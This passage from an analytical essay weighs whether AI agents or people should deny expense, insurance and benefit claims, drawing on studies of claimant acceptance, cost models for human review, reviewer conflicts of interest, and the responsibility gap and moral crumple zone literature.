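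Claimants often don't know who decided. If the engineer can't see the agent's assessment, she may blame her manager for a denial he approved without much thought. He could also tell her that "the system" flagged her claim, even if he wanted to save the $40 himself. Choi and Chao's results suggest she might then accept the denial more readily.

### Choosing a decision-maker in advance

People's preferences before a decision can differ from their reactions afterwards. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe a survey of about 4,000 people. Most (56%) wanted a person to decide whether they owed a traffic fine of several hundred dollars, but 56.4% wanted an algorithm to decide whether they would get a small gift card from a coffee shop.

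Accuracy had a stronger effect. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% chose the more accurate one. When people had no information about accuracy, 65% chose the person. An employer might therefore win more trust by publishing how often its agent's proposed denials are wrong than by having a manager sign each one.

Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* summarises an online experiment that the University of Portsmouth ran with a Max Planck institute in Germany. Participants preferred to have an algorithm make the decisions, but they were less satisfied with its decisions than with those made by people and considered them less fair.

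### Imagined losses and older software

Most of the employees in these studies only imagined losing money, and the students in Choi and Chao's game lost only a little time. Someone who reads about a missing bonus in an online survey may react differently from an engineer who needs her $180 back before her card bill is due.

Participants also had to pay unusually close attention to who had decided. Choi and Chao excluded 66 of the 243 students in their first experiment for reasons such as not remembering who made the decision or what it was. That makes sense in an experiment, but a busy employee may not notice whether a denial came from an agent or the finance department.

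The studies may also be a poor guide to how people react to language models. Newman's participants read about "an algorithm", and Choi and Chao's mostly about a system trained on personnel data or supplied with company policies. None of them could argue with the system. An agent built on a language model can ask the engineer about the moved meeting and respond to her objections. This might make her feel heard, or annoy her more if the answer never changes.

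Attitudes may also have changed as people have become used to chatbots, though research on essay marking suggests that some distrust remains. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* describes a study in which university students could not reliably tell whether a person or AI had marked their work, but their confidence in the grade dropped when they learned it came from AI.

### Accepting a wrongful denial

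People can accept a denial that is wrong. If claimants accept an agent's answer because they think it has no motives, the employer may get fewer complaints even if the agent makes many mistakes. Garvey and colleagues say AI agents may partly bypass people's resistance to unfavourable treatment, and discuss the ethical concerns. Choi and Chao warn that employees may too readily accept a discriminatory decision from AI.

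A claimant who blames nobody may also be less likely to appeal, but these experiments don't show whether that happens. Choi and Chao define acceptance as not challenging a decision, but measured it by asking participants how acceptable the decision was. Newman and colleagues measured perceived fairness and commitment to the employer. The engineer could find a denial unacceptable and still not want to spend an hour contesting $40. She could also appeal a decision by an agent she considers impartial, because she has since found the client's email about the meeting.

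An employer could test this on real denials that an agent recommended and a manager approved. If the law allowed it, half of the notices, chosen at random, would mention the agent's part in the decision, and the other half would mention only the manager. All of them would explain how to appeal. If the true appeal rates were 5% in one group and 3% in the other, the test would need about 1,500 denials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few employers deny that many expense claims in a year, but a software vendor could combine data from many customers. The vendor should also have people recheck a sample of the denials that nobody appealed, because a drop in appeals matters most if those appeals would have succeeded.

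Employers can also make it clearer that the agent may be wrong. HKUST (2026), where Chao works, recommends explaining AI decisions in plain language, without too much technical detail, and mentioning human oversight and ways to appeal. The engineer's notice could say that software compared her bill with the travel policy and may have missed something, and name a person who will review the bill if she replies.

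## What are the arguments for and against reserving denials for people?

Claimants don't seem to mind a denial more when it comes from a machine, so hurt feelings are a weak reason to reserve denials for people. Better reasons are the harm a wrongful denial does and what a payer owes someone whose claim it denies. The arguments against are that human reviewers also make bad decisions, their time costs money, and whoever funds the scheme pays for the claims that reviewers wrongly approve.

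### Who bears the loss

When an agent wrongly approves a claim, the payer loses money, but it has staff and records for finding such mistakes, and an employer can often recover the sum from later pay. A claimant who is wrongly denied loses the money and has to do the work of getting it back. The engineer, for example, would have to notice that $40 was missing, find the clause that covers late checkouts and persuade someone to read it.

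A patient can lose much more while appealing a mistaken denial. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) recounts the allegations of Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in the nH Predict lawsuit. In December 2023, ten days after she entered a nursing facility following a collapse, Clemens learned that her insurer would not pay for her to stay. She could not walk without help, eat solid food or say more than a few words at a time. She appealed immediately and lost a day later. She went home on January 3, fell three days after that and suffered a severe brain bleed. These allegations don't prove that a doctor would have let her stay, but if they are true, a prompt appeal did not protect her.

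Nowak (2026) makes a similar argument about humanitarian aid in *AllotNet*, which describes a model designed to help aid organisations rank households when there isn't enough for everyone. The model's governing rule lets it build a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak argues that technology can change aid work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but must change it slowly where a mistake means someone loses their aid. Nowak also argues that the final decision should stay with a person whom people can ask "why?".

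This argument is weaker when money is limited, as it is in humanitarian aid. The 2025 humanitarian appeals raised $12 billion of the $47.4 billion they requested. If an organisation has money for 500 households and the software ranks a family 900th, that family will probably get nothing, even though the software never rejected it. A reviewer could move the family up the queue only by moving another one down, so approving one claim can harm another claimant.

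Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the same point about welfare in *A Right to a Human Decision*, arguing that when a human reviewer wrongly grants a benefit, the money could have gone to someone in need. This matters less for expenses and wages, because an employer that wrongly pays for one person's minibar still owes the engineer her $40. The claimant's loss from a wrongful denial is therefore a stronger reason to reserve denials for people when the payer owes each valid claim separately than when claimants compete for a fixed sum.

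### Reasons from someone who can answer questions

People denied money they believe they are owed can reasonably ask why. An agent can write a clear reason, but the person who signs it may not be able to explain it further. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to use AI in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee signs the decision if she agrees. If she doesn't, she revises it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The tool is meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

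Suppose a claimant says he quit his job because the workplace was unsafe, and his claim is denied because his account was not found credible. If he asks the referee why she doubted him, she may have to work out an answer from a ruling she did not write. In five minutes, she could have read the ruling but probably not the transcript. A referee who had spent three hours on the case could tell him which part of his testimony she disbelieved, and he could correct her if she had misunderstood it.

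A language model can also answer follow-up questions, but its answer may be a new justification that has little to do with how it reached the recommendation. It also can't admit a mistake on the payer's behalf unless someone authorizes it to. People invent justifications too, but a manager can tell the engineer that he never saw her note, which explains what went wrong.

Huq doubts that a duty to give reasons requires a human decision. Governments do many things without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that software rests on reasons, because its designers chose its purpose, data and criteria in advance. Those choices may be harder to manipulate afterwards than a judge's stated reasons.

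This works well for a fixed rule. If an employer caps hotel rates at $150, someone has already decided what matters, and the engineer can check the result. It works less well for the words "optional extras", because nobody decided in advance whether a late checkout was optional. A court's decision not to hear a case also isn't much like a denial, because the engineer says that her employer owes her money, and an employer that keeps it should be able to explain why.

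A payer could let software deny a claim and have a person explain the denial afterwards. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. If a claimant contested a denial and a person then examined the claim and answered her questions, she would get her reasons even though software made the first decision. But she would have to start the process herself, which many people with small claims won't do.

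### Being open to judgment in turn

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. They call this role-reversibility and see it as part of self-government. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be a defendant herself, so she judges with a sense of "there but for the grace of god". On their view, the legal system will be ready for robots to act as judges once they are also defendants.

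This argument applies even if people are no more accurate than machines. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, that it supports keeping some human judgment even if machines become better in every utilitarian respect.

Their main example is the criminal jury, where much more is at stake than in an expense claim, but the idea carries over to some extent. The engineer's manager also claims hotel costs. If he reads "optional extras" harshly this month, someone may do the same with his claim next month, a risk an expense agent doesn't face because it will never be $40 out of pocket.

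Many human reviewers don't trade places with the people whose claims they judge, however. A welfare caseworker may never need benefits, a senior executive may have a separate and more generous travel policy, and an engineer doesn't get a turn at judging her manager's claims. Role-reversibility therefore supports review only by people who are subject to the same rules.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. For instance, a company could require the finance director who writes the agent's policy to submit her own hotel bills to the agent. The agent would still risk nothing, but she would have a reason to make its instructions fair.

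### Exceptions that nobody foresaw

People who write rules can't foresee every case. Whoever wrote IFF's ban on minibar expenses presumably didn't mean to deny anyone a bottle of water, and a person reading the claim could have seen that.

Ziegler gives a much larger example, Medicare, which since 1965 has covered only care that is "reasonable and necessary". Neither Congress nor the health department has given the phrase a binding definition, and critics call the results inconsistent. But patients differ and medicine changes, so a precise rule would deny needed care to some people with unusual cases. Ziegler cites research suggesting that this has happened in private insurance, where companies have replaced broad standards with stricter rules.

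This argument works better against rigid rules than against software. A language-model agent can consider the engineer's note about the moved meeting, while staff at Michigan's unemployment agency followed the same decision trees as their computer. An employer that wants unusual cases handled well should test both its agent and its managers on them.

The argument for reserving denials for people is stronger when the policy does exclude an expense but paying it would be kind. For example, an employee might learn during a work trip that her father has died and, too upset to travel, stay an extra night that her employer's policy does not cover. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Software could follow an instruction to pay for bereaved employees' hotels, but in their view it would be applying another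 rule rather than showing mercy.

Huq answers that nobody is entitled to mercy because it is discretionary, so the hope of receiving it is a poor basis for a right to a human decision. He is probably correct about that right, but an employer that wants to be able to show mercy still needs a person with the authority to grant it to see the claim before it is denied. Mercy is therefore a good reason for an employer to choose human denials, but a weaker reason for the law to require them.

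### Would a person decide better?

Huq considers several justifications for a right to a human decision, including accuracy, participation and reasoned treatment, and concludes that none supports a general right. He thinks software often makes fewer mistakes than people at tasks it is suited to. In 2018, for example, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to relying on human decisions and found such pipes far less often.

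Human discretion can also lead to different outcomes in similar cases. Starting in 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies also found that racial disparities increased. Similarly, managers with discretion over late checkouts could refund one team's $40 but not another's.

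A human decision may not be more dignified either. A manager may deny a claim because he dislikes the employee. Someone asking for sick pay because of depression might reasonably prefer that her manager never read the file. Huq suggests that an impersonal system could spare welfare claimants from having a powerful stranger assess their failings.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the inference that machines would make better decisions because people's decisions are flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which comparisons between people and machines tend to leave out. A manager's inconsistency is a reason to improve his decisions, but it doesn't show that an agent would weigh the engineer's circumstances properly.

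Huq's argument is about governments using machine learning, mostly to make predictions from large amounts of past data. He thinks machines are unsuitable where such data is lacking or where the decision has an ethical or other normative element. Whether a fake receipt is likely to recur is a prediction, but deciding whether the engineer's late checkout was "optional" partly requires judging what an employer can fairly expect her to pay for. Huq also wrote before employers used language models to read expense policies, so neither his praise of software nor his warnings apply directly to expense agents.

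One of his objections concerns a system similar to approve-only automation, in which only people who lose are offered human review. He argues that wealthier and better-informed people would be more likely to ask for review, as would some people whose claims are invalid. The reviewer could not easily tell honest people from dishonest ones and would wrongly approve some claims. Approve-only automation removes the need to ask for review, but the risk of wrongful approvals remains.

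Huq would rather correct the system than individual decisions, and he tentatively proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". If an agent treats every late checkout as optional, returning the engineer's $40 does not help her colleagues. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes Huq as calling for better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the right to a human decision has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity, and wants the law to find other ways to foster human agency.

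But an employer needs a way to find out that its agent is wrong about late checkouts, and a manager who overrules the agent provides one. Huq accepts that individual reviews, alongside audits, may help diagnose faults in a system. An employer that dropped the reviews would have to put more effort into the audits.

Human review also takes longer, since a manager may need a week to give an answer that an agent can give in seconds. An early denial can be useful if it lets a patient appeal or ask for a different treatment sooner. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, suggest automating requests that clearly qualify, because insurers approve most requests anyway and their reviewers would have more time for difficult ones. They want thorough human review before a denial, even if this saves less time. They would also require insurers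 to attest that medical professionals assess complex requests without an AI-written summary and recommended denial.

### What is a review worth?

A human review can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose an agent proposes to deny a claim that has probability p of being valid. A wrongful denial causes a loss L, and a human review costs c. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Automatic denial has an expected cost of pL, because the loss occurs only if the claim is valid, while a review always costs c. Automatic denial is therefore cheaper only if p is below c/L.

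If a manager's time costs $48 an hour and a review takes ten minutes, each review costs $8. For a small claim, where a wrongful denial causes a $100 loss, skipping the review is worthwhile only if fewer than 8% of the agent's denials are wrong. For a large claim, where the loss is $4,000, that share must be below 0.2%, or one in 500.

These figures count the claimant's whole loss. They don't subtract the payer's saving, because the payer owed that money and shouldn't get credit for keeping it. If they did, the $100 would cancel out and a wrongful denial would appear to cause almost no loss.

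Automatic approval works the same way. It is cheaper than a review only if (1 − p)A is less than c, where A is the loss from a wrongful approval and 1 − p is the chance that the claim is invalid. With A = $100, p must be above 92%, and with A = $4,000, it must be above 99.8%.

If a wrongful denial and a wrongful approval cause equal losses, this comparison treats approvals and denials alike. Software would approve the clearest valid claims, deny the clearest invalid ones and send the rest to a person. Automating only approvals can be justified on cost only if a wrongful denial causes a larger loss (L) than a wrongful approval (A). It often does. The claimant may lose time and peace of mind as well as the money, and she can usually afford the loss less easily than her employer can. The employer can also recover some wrongful payments. If L is $200 and A is $50 for the same $100 claim, software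 could deny it automatically only if the probability that it is valid (p) is below 4%, but could approve it automatically if p is above 84%.

An $8 review is never worth the money for very small claims. If wrongly paying or wrongly denying a claim costs $10, software that always chooses the more likely answer will lose at most $5 per claim on average, less than the review would cost. But it would also automatically deny a $10 parking receipt with a 45% chance of being valid, which few employees would accept. An employer could avoid this by paying all such claims, and would lose little if most are valid.

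### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers are less reliable than this. Suppose they wrongly deny 40% of the valid claims that the agent flags and wrongly approve 5% of the invalid ones. Reviewing a claim then costs c + 0.4pL + 0.05(1 − p)A on average. For a $100 claim, with L and A both equal to $100, this comes to $13 + $35p. Automatic denial costs $100p, so review is cheaper only if p is above 20%. The table gives the limits for both sizes of claim, with L and A equal.

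| Cheapest choice | $100 claim | $4,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reviewer: deny automatically | p below 8% | p below 0.2% |
| Accurate reviewer: approve automatically | p above 92% | p above 99.8% |
| Fallible reviewer: deny automatically | p below 20% | p below 8% |
| Fallible reviewer: approve automatically | p above 64% | p above 70% |

The limit for automatically denying large claims rises fortyfold, mainly because reviewers approve some invalid claims. At p = 1%, nearly all the flagged $4,000 claims are invalid, so a reviewer who approves 5% of the invalid ones costs the payer an average of $198 per claim and saves claimants only $24. If the reviewer never approved an invalid claim, the limit would be about 0.3% instead of 8%. This supports Huq's warning that human review can add more mistakes than it removes.

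Worse reviewers can make review pointless. If they caught only 20% of the wrongful denials, then at every value of p, either automatic approval or automatic denial would cost less than an $8 review of a $100 claim. An employer with such managers could fairly say that human review wastes money, but for claims with an even chance of being valid, automatic approval would solve that problem as well as automatic denial.

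### The payer's own calculation

A payer that considers only its own losses will deny far too many claims. Suppose 5% of employees appeal when their employer wrongly denies a $100 claim, the share Cigna expected to appeal its PxDx denials. Suppose also that they all win, and that each appeal costs the employer the $100 it owed plus $60 in staff time. A wrongful denial then costs the employer an average of $8, which is 5% of $160. If L is $8 instead of $100, automatic denial is cheaper than an $8 review unless the claim is certain to be valid.

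Even that understates the problem, because the employer must also pay the valid claims that a careful review finds. If half of the flagged claims are valid, reviewing them all and paying the valid ones costs the employer an average of $58 per flagged claim, compared with $4 for denying them all.

A penalty could remove this incentive, but it would have to be large. If only 5% of employees appeal, each successful appeal would have to cost the employer more than $2,160 to make it cheaper to review and pay a $100 claim than to deny it, even if the claim is certain to be valid. An employee in California who wins her attorney's fees might cost her employer that much, but few people go to court over $100.

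Most employers don't behave this badly, partly because employees who can't get their money back may complain, stop travelling or leave. Mello and colleagues also say that insurers have incentives both to approve and to deny claims. Faster approvals can save them administrative work, while cheaper reviews can make it easier to deny or delay care. But the payer bears the whole loss from a wrongful approval and often only a small part of the loss from a wrongful denial, so it will probably worry more about wrongful approvals.

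Requiring a person to make each denial partly offsets this, because it makes denials more expensive. Huq describes the right to a human decision as a kind of friction on government power, and thinks its value depends on what the government is doing. For small claims, the friction is useful because the added expense gives the payer a reason to pay doubtful ones, as Cigna did before PxDx, though most of the friction is lost if the review is only nominal.

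### What would justify an absolute ban?

Costs alone can justify having a competent person review most proposed denials, especially when the claims are large or the harm is hard to reverse. But they can't justify a total ban on automatic denial, because whatever L and c are, p can be low enough to make automatic denial cheaper.

A supporter of a ban could argue that payers owe claimants a human decision whatever it costs. One reason is role-reversibility, the idea that whoever judges a claim should be someone who could be in the claimant's position. Another is that claimants should get reasons from someone who can answer for them. These arguments are more convincing for sick pay or a fraud dispute than for a parking receipt. Both require a person who considers the claim rather than just signing the denial.

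Someone who rejects those arguments could still favour a ban because payers can't be trusted to estimate p. The payer usually chooses the agent, defines the categories and keeps the records, and it saves money if it sets p too low. Mello and colleagues warn that a tool trained on an insurer's past decisions may treat the denials among them as correct. It could then report high confidence in a denial because the insurer has wrongly denied similar claims for years.

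Even an honest payer would struggle to show that p is low enough for large claims. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of its denials of one kind are wrong, it would have to recheck about 1,500 of them and find no valid claims. Few employers deny that many $4,000 claims of one kind. For the 8% limit on small claims, rechecking 36 denials would be enough. A payer that lacks this evidence should have a person decide. This is a reason to prohibit automatic denial only until the evidence exists.

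A general ban would be easier to understand than a limit that varies with p, L and c, but people would also have to review claims that almost nobody would dispute.

### Duplicates, missed deadlines and strangers

The case for automatic denial is strongest for exact duplicates. Suppose the engineer accidentally forwards her hotel bill twice. The invoice number, date and amount match, and her employer has already paid her the $180. If an accurate review costs $8, automatic denial is cheaper when p is below about 4.4%, and p should be close to zero for a true duplicate. The reason "We paid this bill on May 3" fully explains the denial, and she can check it against her bank account. Huq notes that when a rule fixes in advance which facts matter, a human reviewer will rarely have anything to add.

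But claims can look identical without being duplicates. An employee may buy two $6 train tickets on the same day, or two colleagues may split a restaurant bill and each submit the same receipt. The engineer may also resubmit a bill because the software returned it the first time. An agent should therefore treat a claim as a duplicate only if it can confirm that the same person has already been paid for the same expense, which a similar amount on the same date doesn't prove.

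Software can count the days to a legal deadline better than people can, but determining when the period began is often harder. Suppose the engineer has 180 days from receiving a denial of her MRI to appeal, and she appeals 190 days after the date on the letter. If the letter first went to her old address and reached her two weeks late, her appeal is on time. The law may also excuse a late appeal if she was seriously ill or the payer misled her. If the scan costs $4,000, even a 1% chance that her appeal is on time or excusable justifies an accurate $8 review.

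An employer's own deadline is a weaker ground for denial, since the RadioShack court held that employees in California do not lose their right to reimbursement by missing one. An agent that automatically denied late expenses there would make the same legal mistake on every late claim. Elsewhere the deadline may be binding, but a manager could still waive it for someone who had been in hospital. Automatic denial is easiest to defend when the start date is certain, no exception exists and nobody has the power to extend the deadline, because a human reviewer could then only repeat the calculation.

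An employer may owe money to someone its payroll database does not list as an employee. A job applicant may have been promised her train fare, and a former employee such as Richard Stuart may still be owed for work he did before he left. A contractor may have a right to expenses under her contract, or may dispute whether she is a contractor at all, as the drivers in the Uber case did. Strangers often send companies fake invoices, and an agent could reject these by denying every claim from a person missing from the database, but it could also deny people who are owed money.

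Whether a review is worth its cost also depends on the size of the claim. An accurate $8 review is worthwhile for a $100 claim only if more than 8% of such claims are valid, but for a job applicant's $400 flight the threshold is 2%. If 3% are valid, the flight should be reviewed and the $100 claim should not. The agent could also search for an interview invitation or a contract before proposing a denial, which would separate many of the valid claims from the fake invoices. The applicant has no manager to ask and no access to the expense app. If the denial comes from an email address that doesn't accept replies, she may have no practical way to tell anyone that the company invited her.

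## Who should hold the power to deny, and who answers for a mistake?

An employer that reserves denials for people still has to decide which people. The claimant's manager is the usual choice, but a finance officer, a reviewer with no stake in the budget, or a joint committee of managers and workers could do it. The employer could also let the agent deny claims and offer employees an appeal to a person. The choice affects whether the engineer gets her $40 for the late checkout, and who has to answer to her if a denial is wrong.

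### Five candidates

Her manager knows the client and may already know that the meeting moved. She can also ask him about a denial the next morning. But the $40 comes out of his budget, and she may not want to argue with the person who decides her next pay rise. Favouritism is probably a bigger risk than thrift, since $40 hardly matters to a department that spends $100,000 a year on travel.

Finance officers know the policy better than most managers and see claims for late checkouts from every team, so they are more likely to treat those claims alike. They have no travel budget of their own to protect, although the finance director may judge them by how much the company spends. But they usually know nothing about the trip beyond what is in the claim.

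An independent reviewer could be someone from another division or, in a small firm, an outside accountant. Independence depends largely on who appoints the reviewer. De Troya and colleagues explain that in the Netherlands, the city council appoints the municipal ombudsman, who reports back to the council, and city officials have to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. An expense reviewer who reports to the finance director would have much less freedom to disagree with finance. But an independent reviewer costs more, takes longer and starts out knowing nothing about the engineer's trip.

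The employer and the workers would each choose half the members of a joint committee. Its members would claim their own hotel bills under the same policy, which fits the idea of role-reversibility. But a committee that meets once a month is slow, and an employee may not want six colleagues to read about her depression in a sick pay claim. It is also hard to say who answers for a decision that six people made together.

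The agent is by far the fastest and will never deny the engineer's claim out of dislike. But it follows the payer's instructions, uses only what is in the records, and makes only the exceptions that someone has written down. It can't be held accountable for a mistake, so the engineer depends on whoever hears her appeal, and most claimants never appeal.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the case | Conflict of interest | Time | Power to make exceptions | Answerability |
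|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Good | Serious: own budget, personal ties | Little | Good, within a spending limit | Good: she can ask him directly |
| Finance officer | Fair: knows the policy, not the trip | Moderate: works for the payer | Fair | Fair, if the policy allows it | Fair, if the notice gives a name |
| Independent reviewer | Poor at first | Slight | Good, but slow and costly | Depends on the mandate | Good, with written reasons |
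| Joint committee | Poor on the case, good on normal practice | Both sides' interests, in balance | Slow | Good, and it can propose new rules | Weak: shared among members |
| Agent with a human appeal | Only what is in the records | No stake, but the payer's instructions | Seconds, longer on appeal | Poor until she appeals | None until she appeals |

The ratings rest on judgment. Nobody seems to have run these five arrangements on the same claims and compared the results.

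The choice is closest between the manager and the finance officer. The manager knows more, but a finance officer can find out about the moved meeting by sending one message to him or the engineer. The manager can't get rid of his conflict of interest so easily. A finance officer should therefore make the denial, after asking what happened. The manager's knowledge is still useful for approvals, so he should be able to approve a flagged claim within his usual limit. If he doesn't want to, the claim goes to finance, and no manager can deny a claim alone. Some managers will send every flagged claim to finance to avoid an argument, but that only gives the employer a few more reviews to do.

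An independent reviewer is better than a committee for appeals because one person can answer sooner and keep medical details private. The committee is better for disputes about the policy itself, which affect many people and are seldom urgent.

### Authority over the rules

A manager who denies one claim for a late checkout costs one employee $40. If the finance controller adds a line to the agent's policy classing late checkouts as optional extras, and staff claim 600 of them a year, that line could cost employees $24,000 a year. The controller would probably need a second signature to spend that much on furniture, but may be able to add the line alone.

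The person who sets a threshold has similar power. Suppose 10 claims in 1,000 have a fraud score of 80 or more, and 40 have a score of 70 or more. Whoever lowers the threshold for investigation from 80 to 70 sends 30 more claims per 1,000 to an investigator without reading any of them.

Careful case reviewers can't fully make up for a bad rule. A finance officer might read the engineer's note, believe it and still deny the claim, because the controller changed the policy months earlier to exclude late checkouts.

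The Dutch city that de Troya and colleagues studied has a fairly clear chain of responsibility for its rules. An official called the product owner manages Avola, the city's welfare-benefits software, and legal experts check that its rules match the law. The city's aldermen decide whether to approve such a system before caseworkers use it, and they report to the city council. But the researchers warn that the link between cases and rules is weak. If the city handles each complaint separately, nobody may notice that many have the same cause and ask the developer to fix it.

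An employer can have this problem too. IFF changed its minibar rule after the software flagged a bottle of water, but a complaint can change a rule only if it reaches someone with the power to edit it.

Each rule should therefore have a named owner who does not also decide individual claims, for the same reason that accountants separate duties over payments. Before changing a rule, the owner should count the past claims the change would have affected, get a second person's approval and tell employees. Ramp makes the counting easier because its agent evaluates recent expenses after an administrator saves a new version of the policy. This can take up to 24 hours, and the owner could then see roughly how many expenses the new line affects. If the line about late checkouts turns out to be a mistake, the employer can use the policy versions in Ramp's log to look for everyone who lost money because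 of it and repay them, including those who never complained.

### The responsibility gap

Some vendors present the lack of an obvious decision-maker as a benefit. ChatFin's *Transforming Expense Management with AI Agents*, a marketing page, promises less conflict over rejected expenses because it is "not the manager saying 'no'" but the system applying a consistent rule. The page offers no evidence that conflict falls. The claim is also misleading, because someone at the employer chose the rule and turned the system on. If a manager tells an employee that the system denied her claim, and finance tells her that managers have the final say, she has nobody to argue with.

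Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do. On his account, people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over it. Normally the operator has that control, because the manual explains how the machine will behave. If the machine behaves differently because of a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

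One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense to the company. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

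An expense agent fits this description only partly. Matthias distinguished systems whose rules people can read and correct from neural networks, whose contents they can't inspect. An agent built on a language model combines the two, because people can read the policy but not the workings of the model that interprets it. If the agent applies a $150 hotel cap, people can easily find out who set it. But if it counts a late checkout as one of the "optional extras", neither the controller who wrote that phrase nor the company that trained the model chose that result.

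Matthias rejected having an expert check the machine's work. Discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, he argued that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machine. That objection doesn't apply to approve-only automation, because the agent still saves work on approvals.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of at least four problems. He described a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves the blame. In the second, the people who use a system can't explain their decisions to someone who asks. In the third, public bodies can't explain theirs to citizens. In the fourth, the people who design or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job.

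Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and companies had such gaps long before AI, because when many people each do a small part of something, each has an excuse. In the case of the late checkout, the controller wrote an ambiguous phrase, the vendor supplied a model that misread it, and the reviewer trusted the recommendation. They therefore doubt that new liability laws are enough. Even if a court ordered the employer to pay the engineer $40, there might be nobody who could tell her what went wrong.

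*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists several other replies to Matthias, including a proposal for vicarious responsibility. A dog's owner apologises and pays when the dog bites a neighbour, even if she couldn't have foreseen it, and an employer could similarly take responsibility for its agent. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. That is more plausible when every option wrongs someone, as when an aid organisation has too little money to help every family in need, than for a hotel bill that the employer can easily afford.

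A simpler reply is available for claims to money. Matthias mostly treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, but an employer can owe money for something it neither foresaw nor controlled. If the engineer's contract covers the late checkout, her employer owes her $40 however the agent reached its conclusion.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes people blame the wrong person for a mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

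One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room did not directly show the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, and they got it wrong because that tank stayed full. The plant's managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor. Newspapers mainly blamed human error.

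Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. There the press blamed the computer, and many of the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiries, after investigators had found the manufacturer at fault.

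An expense reviewer's position is more like that of the operators at Three Mile Island. His name is in the log and he could have opened the receipt, so anyone who reads the log later will probably assume he was in control. If he had a dozen reports to approve that morning and saw only the agent's summary, he had much less control than that reader would assume. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same risk for a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and is blamed for missing a dangerous recommendation.

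Elish was writing about how the public assigns blame, mostly in the United States, not about legal liability. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. In four experiments, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. It was unclear which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants gave a human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined being that human member themselves. They apparently thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. The bank was imaginary and the researchers did not register their plans in advance, so the effect at a real employer could be smaller.

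Claimants can get the blame too. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in fictional cases involving generative AI, such as a loss of data. Of these jurors, 36% put some of the blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again, this time only among the company that deployed the AI, its user and the victim. When jurors had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

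None of these cases involved a denied claim, but something similar could easily happen with one. A finance department can't discipline its software, so it may blame the engineer for not writing a clearer note.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) proposes that responsibility should lie with people who have both the discretion to decide and something to lose. People in a moral crumple zone have something to lose but no real discretion. The controller who wrote the rule about late checkouts has plenty of discretion, but she may have nothing to lose from a wrongful denial unless the employer traces it back to her rule.

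### Payer, vendor and reviewer

Whoever is legally liable for a mistake has to pay the claimant. Often a different person is accountable internally, which means explaining the mistake and preventing the next one. An employer that confuses the two may punish a reviewer for a debt the employer itself owed.

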